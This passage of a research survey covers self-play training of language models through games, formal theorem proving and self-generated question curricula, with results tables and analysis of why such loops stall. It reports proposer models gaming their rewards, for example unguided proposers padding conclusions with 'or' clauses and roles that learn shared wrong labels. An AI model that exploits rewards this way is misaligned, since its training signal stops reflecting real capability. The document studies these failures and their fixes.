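where A is SPIRAL's advantage. The first score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, how clearly it is structured and whether it appeals to general principles. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent over the course of the game.

Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.8. It counts for 0.8 + 0.2, or 1, with the best possible reasoning and −0.2 with the worst, so training can discourage winning moves. Among losses, the formula oddly makes training discourage good reasoning more strongly than bad. A loss with an advantage of −0.8 counts for −0.6 with the best reasoning but only −0.2 with the worst.

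The model still improved on its starting point. It scored 76% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and its score on AMC-23, another mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 60%. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers on the 30-question exam. Its score on a programming test rose by about 10 points, to 77.9%. Without ψ, the AIME score fell by 6.7 points, or two questions.

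Stratagem's advantage over SPIRAL is less certain. When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL with its official code, it scored only 45% on AMC-23, below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported 55% for training on the same three games. Compared with Liu and colleagues' figures, Stratagem scores the same on the 2024 AIME, lower on the 2025 exam (13.3% against 16.7%) and slightly higher on MATH500 (76% against 74.2%). The two SPIRAL runs differ by 10 points on AMC-23, which is more than Stratagem differs from the original SPIRAL run on any of these three tests.

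### Generating new games

Three games offer little variety, and a model trained on them for longer stops improving. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write new ones. Each new game builds on one of three templates based on SPIRAL's games. Fixed code handles the rewards and controls what each player can see. The language model writes only the parts that differ between games, such as the rules for which moves are legal and who has won.

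A program that runs without errors may still implement a different game from the one its written rules describe. To catch this, a second model from another family writes another version from the same rules. The system runs both versions with the same moves and rejects the game if their results ever differ. It also rejects duplicate games.

This produced 26 new games. Li and colleagues combined them with SPIRAL's three and expanded the resulting 29 families into 336 variants. Some variants change the size of the game, such as using a five-by-five board. Others change a rule, such as banning the centre square on the first move. About half change only how the game appears in text.

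With so many variants, the model plays each one only a few times, so a separate running average for each is unreliable. Li and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of two estimates:

b = (K × ȳ + 4m) / (K + 4).

Here ȳ is the average reward in K other recent games of the same variant and role, and m is the reward predicted from the variant's rules and size, based on results across all the games. If four other games average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The method, called CRAB, also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's position was before each move.

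The model first learns to imitate games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played against itself. It then plays against a copy of itself. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. All the imitation runs used the same teacher and the same amount of text.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation, non-game problems | Imitation, SPIRAL's games | Imitation, GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
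|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitation. Self-play adds 2.4 and 2.8 points to the two Qwen models' scores, but only 0.9 and 0.3 to the other two. The smallest gains may partly reflect checkpoint selection, since the self-play scores appear to come from each run's best checkpoint, while the imitation scores come from the last. When SPIRAL's separate averages replaced CRAB as the baseline, self-play on the new games left two of the four models slightly worse than before.

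Adding more kinds of games helped more than adding more examples. With the number of example games held constant, the smaller Qwen model scored 59.1 after imitating play from 4 game families and 63.5 after imitating play from 23. With all 29 families, about 1,000 examples were enough to reach 62.3, and further examples added almost nothing. These tests used imitation only, so they show that a wider variety of games improves imitation training, but not yet that it improves self-play.

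On the smaller Qwen model, training on the new games beat training on SPIRAL's mainly in mathematics, by 6.1 points. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games involve arithmetic, such as adding up the values of a hand or hitting a target sum. So part of this transfer comes from ordinary practice with numbers.

### Would any reinforcement learning give the same gain?

Reinforcement learning is not enough by itself to raise benchmark scores. Training a model to play poker against Mistral, with the same base model, game and settings as SPIRAL's self-play, did not change its benchmark average. But the model may have learned little of anything in that run. A harder test for SPIRAL is a comparison with a run in which the model learns successfully from something other than a game.

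In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues compare SPIRAL with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. Starting from the same base model, the mathematics training scored 46.0 and SPIRAL scored 44.5. The revision tests models differently, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Games therefore have no special advantage for improving reasoning in this model, but the result supports the narrower claim that they can achieve nearly as much without any mathematics problems.

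As with the proposer-solver systems, part of the gain may come from better-presented answers rather than better reasoning. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the untrained model worked examples in its prompt. Models that are already post-trained provide a better check. SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 74.1 to 75.9, while training it to imitate the games lowered the score to 71.9. SPIRAL also raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model from 59.7 to 61.7. The base model gained 8 to 9 points, about four times as much, which suggests that much of its gain came from abilities that ordinary post-training also brings out.

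Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of format by removing the reasoning from the game examples and keeping only the final moves. The smaller Qwen model's score fell from 45.5 to 28.8, which rules out learning where to put the answer as the explanation for the gains from imitation. But the moves-only examples also taught the model to answer without thinking, so the low score does not show that the games themselves caused the gains. The non-game problems are a fairer comparison, and for this model they worked as well as SPIRAL's games (60.8 against 60.6). For the Mistral model, they added more than 10 points, while SPIRAL's games added nothing.

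That comparison covers imitation but not self-play. The most informative further control would be to train the same base model with reinforcement learning that rewards correctly formatted reasoning, whatever the answer. If the resulting model matched SPIRAL's score, winning at poker would have contributed little, but if it stayed near the untrained model's score, the outcome of the games would have to explain most of the gain.

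## What happens when self-play in formal mathematics runs for a long time?

In formal mathematics, a model trained by self-play can keep solving new problems after ordinary reinforcement learning has levelled off, but only if the proposer keeps writing useful problems. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty drifts towards long, contrived statements, which give the solver plenty of practice but less help with the problems it has yet to solve.

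### Why formal proof suits self-play

Mathematicians write formal proofs in languages that a computer can check, such as Lean. In Lean, one might state that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every positive whole number n and every x between 0 and 1. To prove it, a person or a model writes commands called tactics, which simplify the goal or split it into parts. The tactics build a complete logical argument, and a program called the kernel checks every step.

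A proposer working in Lean only has to write a statement, without an answer, because Lean's kernel can check whatever proof the solver finds. R-Zero has no such check, and Absolute Zero has one only for questions about programs.

A failed proof attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one, since the statement may be false or merely hard. One remedy is to try to disprove the statement as well, which Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does throughout its training (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Most of its training statements came from a language model that turned about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof can still train on a mistranslated problem by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

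Lean provides no measure of whether a theorem is worth proving, however, and this is where long runs tend to go wrong.

### STP: conjectures from solved problems

A common way to train a theorem prover is expert iteration, in which the model attempts every statement in a collection, trains on its correct proofs and tries again. Progress slows once only hard statements remain. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports an experiment with the proof checker Isabelle in which the model made 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 unproved statements, and only 131 succeeded.

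The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) supplements a collection of existing statements with ones the model writes itself. One model acts as both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it is given a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a supporting result) used in the proof, and it writes a new conjecture. As the solver, it makes 32 attempts at each selected conjecture and each unproved statement in the collection. In the Isabelle experiment, it proved at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it far more correct proofs to learn from.

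The proposer learns by imitating its own best conjectures, which must meet three conditions:

- The solver proves the conjecture at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
- The proof uses the lemma that the proposer saw.
- The shortest proof is not too short for the length of the statement. The system drops the fifth of conjectures with the lowest ratio, which discourages complicated statements with easy proofs.

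The inequality above is one of STP's conjectures. It came from the simpler theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², and expanding the powers helps to prove both. An odder conjecture states that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the theorem it came from already implies that the remainder is 0.

Long training created two further problems. In early runs, the proposer began to generate mostly conjectures about algebraic manipulation, even when it started from a number theory theorem. Dong and Ma therefore matched each unproved statement in the collection to the most similar conjectures, and gave more weight in training to conjectures with more matches. The model could also forget proof techniques over many rounds, so they periodically retrained it from the base model on all the correct proofs it had found.

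STP's main run lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements, compared with a previous best of 13.2% from expert iteration. It also came to outperform expert iteration when both started from the same model.

STP proved a larger share of the provable statements than its score suggests, because many statements in the collection are false. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the statements that remained unproved and found that only 7 were provable. They estimate that a perfect prover would score between 38.7% and 68.5%, so STP had proved roughly two fifths to three quarters of the provable statements.

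The conjectures also helped with problems outside the collection. On miniF2F, a set of high-school-level problems, the final model proved 61.2% with 128 attempts per problem, compared with 58.3% for a version whose final training excluded proofs of the conjectures.

### AlphaProof: variations on one unsolved problem

STP generates conjectures from theorems it has already proved. For its hardest problems, AlphaProof instead starts from the unsolved problem and trains on variations of it at test time, after the main training is over.

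Google's Gemini model writes the variants, guided by examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants. Some variants simplify the target, while others generalize it, propose a lemma or explore an analogy. Gemini uses promising variants as starting points for more, over up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands for each target. AlphaProof then begins training on the variants and the target.

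This is not strictly self-play, because Gemini and the network that searches for proofs are different models, and Gemini does not learn from the results. The curriculum still adapts to some extent, because a scheduler favours variants that AlphaProof solves only some of the time.

The table gives the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing per problem, measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips.

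| Method | Computing per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Putnam university competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The longest training used 1,000 times as much compute as the longest search, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the variants. Hubert and colleagues also used the method at the 2024 Olympiad, where AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of training on each.

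### How Self-Guided Self-Play works

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS). The proposer learns during the run, as in STP, and writes problems related to unsolved targets, as in AlphaProof. SGS also has a guide, which scores the quality of each new problem. The solver, proposer and guide all start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The solver and proposer then train separately, while the guide stays frozen.

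The targets were 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school mathematics to undergraduate level. Bailey and colleagues had filtered out problems that earlier models solved easily, and ones that a model had disproved or judged unprovable. Each of the 200 rounds has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes one related but simpler problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks them.
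3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems it solved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward for each new problem.

That reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

The first factor depends on the solve rate s. It is 1 − s for most problems, but 0 if the solver never succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in the round. The second factor is the guide's score:

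R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and measures how useful the new problem would be for proving the target. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and measures how convoluted the conclusion is. Redundancy is 1 if the problem includes assumptions it does not need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0.

Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of its eight attempts, and this solve rate is not among the highest. R_solve is then 0.75. If the guide gives the problem 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 4.5. A problem with the same solve rate whose conclusion joins four unrelated claims with "or" gets a reward of 0. Before training, the system rescales each round's rewards to between 0 and 1.

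The "self-guided" method had some human help. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, looked for flaws in the problems it produced and revised the guide's instructions to penalise them, so the guide applies people's judgement of what makes a bad problem as well as the model's own. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its scores in the right format only about half the time.

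### Results of the 200-round run

Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved if the solver had proved it at least once during training. They estimated each method's ceiling, the share of targets it would eventually solve, by fitting a curve to the share solved so far. The estimated ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, which they report as 7% higher than their best reinforcement-learning baseline's. SGS passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

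The baseline trained the solver in the same way, but only on the targets. After 4 million attempts, it had never solved 1,346 of them. SGS solved about 130 of these, or almost 10%, in 8 million attempts. A longer baseline run might have solved some of them too, but its progress had slowed enough that the fitted curve predicted few further gains.

SGS also overtook STP, which had been ahead for roughly the first million attempts. A method that learns more slowly at first can therefore do better in a longer run.

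After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times its size, solved with four attempts at each. The smaller model had made about 1,900 attempts per target, counting those at synthetic problems, and had trained on its successes, so the result does not show that it is the better prover. It does show that long practice on a fixed set of problems can make up for a very large difference in size.

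### What each part contributes

Bailey and colleagues tested several versions of the method with parts removed or replaced.

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Guide | Proposer learns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than no guide, better than the baseline |
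| No targets | No | No | Yes | No better than the baseline |
| Different solver training (CISPO) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No better than CISPO without a proposer |

Showing the proposer an unsolved target made the most difference. Without targets, it learned to write many problems of suitable difficulty, but a solver that practised on them proved no more targets than the baseline. A proposer can therefore do well on a reward based only on solve rate without helping the solver prove more targets.

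Removing only the guide did less damage. The proposer again produced more usable problems than in the full method, but the solver proved fewer targets. After about 4 million attempts, the new problems began to degenerate. Eventually more than 80% had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

An "or" statement is true if any of its parts is true, so adding parts can make a problem more confusing without making it false. This is an easy way to get a low solve rate that is still above zero. For one target about side lengths, the unguided proposer wrote a convoluted series of "or" clauses. The guided proposer instead wrote a version that assumed an order for the lengths, a case that the full proof has to cover.

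The guide's instructions explicitly penalise such conclusions, so their rarity in the full method is unsurprising. The number of targets solved is a better test of the guide's value, and the difference there is small, with estimated ceilings 1.6 points apart. When Bailey and colleagues removed the last 30% of the data from the main run and refitted the curve, its ceiling fell by 1.6%. In 100 fits to random halves of the data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. These checks don't show how much the ceiling would vary between runs with different random seeds. The full method's lead at every point in training is stronger evidence for the guide.

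Freezing the proposer also prevents it from exploiting its reward, but the solver soon became too strong for the problems the proposer wrote. Fewer of them were usable over time, and the method gradually reverted to ordinary reinforcement learning. AlphaProof's problem-setter is fixed too, but it prepares hundreds of thousands of variants for each target, while the frozen proposer wrote at most one per round.

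The last test changed the solver's training algorithm to CISPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. The solver quickly began to write nearly the same proof on every attempt at a problem. Eight near-identical attempts usually all succeed or all fail, so solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward. The proposer stopped learning, and the estimated ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO alone.

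In the main run, the solver's randomness remained stable, and the synthetic problems seem to have helped with this. The proposer and solver may therefore support each other, with the solver's varied attempts giving the proposer a reward to learn from and suitable new problems helping the solver keep varying its attempts. Bailey and colleagues think CISPO could still work with an added incentive for randomness.

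They also doubt that a frozen guide will be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a problem useful will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to favour the kinds of problems whose targets were proved soon afterwards.

### Did the new problems act as stepping stones?

If the synthetic problems lead the solver towards a target, the solver should be able to learn from more of them as it gets closer to a proof. To check this, Bailey and colleagues took the last 300 targets that SGS solved, divided the rounds before each target's first proof into ten equal periods, and measured how often the problem written for that target was suitable for training. The share of suitable problems rose in the periods closer to the proof.

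Stepping stones would produce this result, but there are other explanations. The solver and the proposer both improved over the run, so new problems may have become more usable even for targets the solver never proved. Some of the rise could also come from better formatting. At the start, only 51.5% of the proposer's outputs contained a problem the system could extract, and training increased that share.

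A comparison with unsolved targets over the same rounds would help to separate these explanations. A better test would be to choose some targets at random, leave out the problems written for them, and see whether the solver still proved those targets. The version without targets comes closest to this test, because it removed all the targeted problems at once and the gain disappeared. That is good evidence that related problems help, but it does not show that any particular target depended on the problems written for it.

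### When can the set of proved theorems keep growing?

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, approach long runs mathematically. They picture all theorems as points in a network, or graph, with links between theorems that are about equally hard for any prover of a given type. Their result rests on five assumptions:

1. Training starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs are known.
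2. If a prover trains on enough examples from a collection of proved theorems, it reaches a success rate of at least p on all but a small share ε of that collection.
3. A prover's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The proposer can find all the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite and well connected, so a large enough share of the links from any finite set of theorems leads outside it.

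In each round, the proposer moves from known theorems to randomly chosen neighbours. If the solver proves a theorem at least half the time, it will prove a neighbour at least a quarter of the time. Eight attempts would then have about a 90% chance of producing a proof. The system discards neighbours with a success rate below p/2 and trains the next solver on the rest.

The fifth assumption determines how fast the set grows. In the simplest case, where the proposer picks every neighbour with equal probability, it requires a number κ such that at least 1/κ of the links from any finite set lead out of it. Chen and Li prove that, with high probability, the number of theorems the solver can prove after t rounds is at least a constant times

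((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ.

The guaranteed number grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). For example, suppose the graph is an infinite tree in which every theorem has three neighbours. At least a third of the links from any finite set lead outside it, so κ can be 3 and ε must be below about 5.6%. If ε is 1%, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% per round and doubles roughly every seven rounds.

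Some graphs do not allow this. One of Chen and Li's examples is a set of puzzles about finding an unknown exponent, in which a single multiplication turns each puzzle into the next and the puzzles form a ring. Only two links lead out of the stretch the solver has mastered, however long it is, so the solver can add at most two puzzles per round. The theory does not establish which kind of graph real mathematics resembles.

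Where growth is exponential, the solver can often reach a theorem by many routes. It has to learn a neighbouring theorem first, but not necessarily a particular one. The process could therefore build on earlier results at every step without producing the same sequence each time.

A growing set of theorems may also lack variety, for example if it consists of ever more complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a few links of any theorem the solver can prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, but the first solver's lie in a single cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second solver has more theorems within a few links.

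A proposer that picks neighbouring theorems at random also gets stuck in clusters. If each theorem has 99 neighbours in its own cluster and 3 in other clusters, the proposer leaves the cluster only about 3% of the time. Chen and Li describe a proposer that favours neighbours with different surroundings, which would leave about 75% of the time in a simple clustered graph with these numbers.

However, variety alone would not direct the proposer towards a chosen set of problems. The theory doesn't include target problems, so the set of proved theorems could grow exponentially without including any that researchers care about. Something similar happened on a small scale when Bailey and colleagues stopped showing their proposer the unsolved problems.

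## Why do self-generated curricula stop producing progress?

Self-generated curricula stall mainly because the generated problems get worse in ways the training system does not measure. R-Zero, the best-studied case, originally ran for three rounds. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-round run on Qwen3-4B-Base, in which the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 in the third round, then fell to 34.60. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar turning point, with scores falling from 49.1 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.58.

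### Wrong labels

R-Zero uses the solver's majority answers as training labels, and 79% of them were correct in the first round. In the tenth round of the longer run, Li, Huang and colleagues found that only 2.06% of the majority answers to valid questions were correct. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later check counted missing answers as wrong and included questions that R-Zero's filter would have removed. Even so, the solver had almost no correct answers left to learn from.

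Labels can get worse because the questions get harder or because the solver gets worse. Harder questions cannot fully explain the decline in R-Zero's labels, since its scores on fixed benchmarks fell too. *AERO* (2026) favours harder questions as the explanation for a different system, in which the accuracy of majority answers fell to 35.06% by the last of five rounds. But label accuracy can also rise, as it did over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), where a model started with some correctly labelled problems and labelled others itself.

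A wrong majority also strengthens itself as training continues. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which each answer's reward is the share of attempts that match it. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other 6 give the right one. The reward is 0.625 for each wrong attempt and 0.375 for each right one. Subtracting the average reward of 0.53 gives the wrong answer an advantage of +0.09 and the right one −0.16. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, which raises its reward the next time. Once all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, and nothing in the reward can correct the mistake.

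### Invalid questions

A question is invalid if, for example, it leaves out a necessary condition, contradicts itself or has several possible readings. Li, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether they were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over the five rounds.

R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions on which the solver's attempts partly agree, raised the share of invalid questions. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed were valid, and an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. This is probably because a solver gives varying answers to both ambiguous and hard questions, and the filter does not distinguish between them. Huang and colleagues had found that the filter raised scores, but over fewer rounds.

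Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions hold the solver back by training it separately on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set and replaced in the other with repaired versions written by GPT-5.6-Sol. The solver scored 46.17 before training, 46.54 after training on the set with invalid questions, and 49.91 after training on the set with repaired ones. They did not train it on the 766 valid questions alone, so the invalid questions may have harmed the solver or merely taken the place of useful practice.

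The proposed remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to answer valid questions and reply "INVALID" to the others, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. During self-play, the solver judges each new question nine times. If the share of rejections, u, is above one half, the proposer's reward is ½ − u, which is negative. Otherwise the solver attempts the question, and the proposer earns most when half of the attempts agree, as in R-Zero. The proposer earns a reward only if the question also passes a check for repetition.

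R-Quest reached its best score, 51.92, in the tenth round. From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol rated at least 94.5% of its questions as valid. That figure may be too high because the solver learned what counts as valid from the same model, but the benchmark scores do not depend on GPT-5.6-Sol's ratings. On a separate set of questions, the final solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones. The reported averages imply that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones, which is tolerable when the proposer can easily write more.

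Even with R-Quest, only 54.69% of the majority answers to valid questions were correct in the tenth round. A loop can apparently keep working despite many wrong labels if most of its questions are valid.

### Repetition

R-Zero penalizes questions whose wording resembles that of others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues point out that this penalty misses questions much like those the proposer wrote in earlier rounds. It also misses questions that differ in wording but require the same reasoning, as when a puzzle about chickens and rabbits becomes one about cars and wheels.

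GPT-4o compared new questions in R-Zero's run with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over the run, while the average repetition penalty fell.

Li, Huang and colleagues show why R-Zero's penalty for similar questions can be too small. In the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the sampled training questions, but R-Zero, which groups questions by wording, had split the largest type into 22 groups. Each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. If 44 questions in a batch of 200 were of one type, each should lose 0.22, but if R-Zero split them evenly into 22 groups, each would lose only 0.01.

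Simple measures of variety can also mislead researchers. Yu and colleagues tracked the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words in R-Zero's questions. This number fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and then recovered, but the questions became much longer at the same time. Longer questions contain more distinct word pairs, so the recovery was largely due to their length.

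R-Diverse instead compares the reasoning that questions require. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second model turns the program into a list of numbers, with similar programs getting similar lists. The proposer loses reward if a question is too close to others in its batch, to any single earlier question or to the earlier questions on average. The solver also trains on some old questions so that it does not forget them.

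In Li, He and colleagues' experiments with R-Diverse, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% and the mathematics score rose for five rounds, to 52.59. The score reached 49.62 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.50 without the comparison of reasoning. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because R-Diverse beat R-Zero's best score by 3.5 points in these experiments but by only 0.7 when Li, Huang and colleagues ran both.

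Some repetition is useful. R-Quest compares each question with K randomly chosen others from its batch and withholds the proposer's reward if the base model labels any of them as the same type. If a share p of the other questions are of that type, the chance of passing is about (1 − p)ᴷ. With K at 8, that is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. Raising K to 16 reduced repetition further but lowered the mathematics score. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that the stricter check discouraged harder versions of familiar problems.

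With only the repetition check removed, R-Quest's score declined mildly but stayed above the untrained model's. With only the validity check removed, the score collapsed late in the run, so invalid questions seem to be the more serious problem over ten rounds.

### Shared errors

A proposer that reads documents can check its answers against them, but it can still misread the documents. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Dr. Zero, a self-play method for agents that answer questions by searching. The proposer uses a source document to write a question and a proposed answer, called the label. The solver must then find the answer by searching.

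If the label is wrong, the solver may learn the error and repeat it on a later question from the same document. When k of the solver's five answers match the label, the proposer's reward is (5 − k)/4 for k from 1 to 4, and 0 for k = 0 or 5. The proposer therefore gets no reward if the solver never reproduces a wrong label, but gets the maximum reward of 1 if the solver reproduces it in exactly one answer.

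After training, Chen and colleagues had a stronger model check the labels and answers against the documents. They measured false agreement, the share of label-answer pairs that matched but were wrong. Between the first and third rounds, it rose from 0.4% to 6.1% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.3% to 8.8% in a 9-billion-parameter model. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from the two roles learning the same mistakes.

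One remedy is to have the model answer each question three times with the document and three times without it, and to train on the question only if the two majority answers match. This reduced false agreement only to 5.7% and 7.2%, probably because all six answers come from the same model and can share its errors.

Their main remedy, CrossFit, divides the documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Each extra solver scores only questions from the other group's documents, so it has never trained on labels from those documents. The main solver still trains on both groups. False agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%.

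| Method | Search benchmarks, 4B model | Search benchmarks, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.4 | 40.9 |
| Dr. Zero | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| With repeated checking | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| With CrossFit | 48.8 | 51.2 |

Chen and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved questions with differently trained scorers to find out why the split works. In the smaller model, splitting individual questions at random cut false agreement only from 5.8% to 5.0%, because questions from one document could fall on both sides of the split. Splitting by document cut it to 0.4%. An independent scorer therefore needs different source material, although it may still share errors from pretraining.

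### A moving target

Another possible cause is that the proposer and solver keep changing in response to each other. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, use a simple model to show how this can send the proposer in the wrong direction. In the model, a solver of ability φ answers a question of difficulty τ correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(τ−φ)). The proposer aims for a success rate of one half, which occurs when τ equals φ.

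Suppose the solver's ability, φ, is 0 and the questions have a difficulty of 0.3. The solver gets 43% right, so the proposer learns to write easier questions. But if φ meanwhile rises to 0.5, the solver would get 55% of the original questions right, and the proposer should have made them harder. Fan and colleagues prove that the direction in which the proposer should adjust difficulty reverses whenever the solver's ability rises from below the difficulty of the current questions to above it.

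In a rerun of R-Zero, the fourth proposer's questions were easier for every version of the solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again. R-Diverse also trains the proposer and solver in response to each other, but its questions became steadily harder overall. The untrained model solved 47.5% of the questions from the first round and 39.0% of those from the fifth. Each new set was also close to the target difficulty, as the solver that the proposer had trained against got between 47% and 50.5% right. Training the roles together can therefore work, at least for five rounds.

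DARC avoids the problem by training the roles separately. The proposer is given a document and a target success rate, and it learns to write questions that a fixed copy of the base model answers at that rate. The proposer's training then stops, and the solver trains on its questions from easy to hard, using labels from a copy of itself that has access to the documents. This makes the curriculum less self-generated, because the order of the questions no longer adapts to what the solver has learned.

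### Can a closed loop learn anything new?

These failures have prompted a more general argument, that a model training only on its own output has no source of new information. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, make this precise. Let X be the ability that the model is meant to acquire, and Pₜ its parameters in round t. The mutual information I(Pₜ; X) measures how much the parameters reveal about X. If generating data and training on it use no other signal about X, then

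I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X).

This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem which says that processing data cannot add information about something else.

Models can still learn from self-play despite this result, because mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to use the information a model already has. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero still had a great deal to learn after receiving them.

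Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) make a similar reply for language models in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that self-play can turn knowledge implicit in a model's parameters into a form the model can learn from. This works best when a problem is easier to set than to solve. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633. A proposer that can multiply can therefore set factoring problems with known answers, and a solver can get better at them without learning any new facts.

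To measure what a learner can extract from data, Liu and colleagues use a quantity called epiplexity. Consider every program P that fits within the learner's limits on size and computing time, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log(1/P(X))],

where X now stands for the data. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average cost of its prediction errors. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the reusable structure that this learner can find. The remaining errors are what still looks random to it. Very easy problems contain little structure, and the structure in very hard ones is out of the learner's reach. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the model's size or reasoning time as training continues, as well as bringing in outside material.

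Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, which they call learnable information gain. They fit a small language model to the questions and answers from one round, then test how well it predicts those from the next:

Cₜ = L(Dₜ) − L(Dₜ₋₁).

Here D is a round's data and L is the small model's average prediction error per token. If the error is 1.20 on the old data and 1.32 on the new, the gain is 0.12. If the model fits perfectly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. The divergence measures how much the rounds' distributions differ, and entropy measures unpredictability.

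A falling gain is a useful warning that accuracy may soon peak. In a 15-round run of a loop based on R-Zero, the gain reached zero in the third round. Accuracy peaked at 42.99% in the fourth round and fell to 28.93% by the end. Across six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

But the measure detects new text even when there is nothing to learn from it. Random characters would score highly because they are hard to predict, whereas epiplexity would treat them as noise. Wang and colleagues' experiment with outside problems suggests the same weakness. Choosing problems by novelty alone worked less well than choosing ones that resembled the solver's failures. Combining the two criteria raised the average mathematics score from 53.55 to 55.67.

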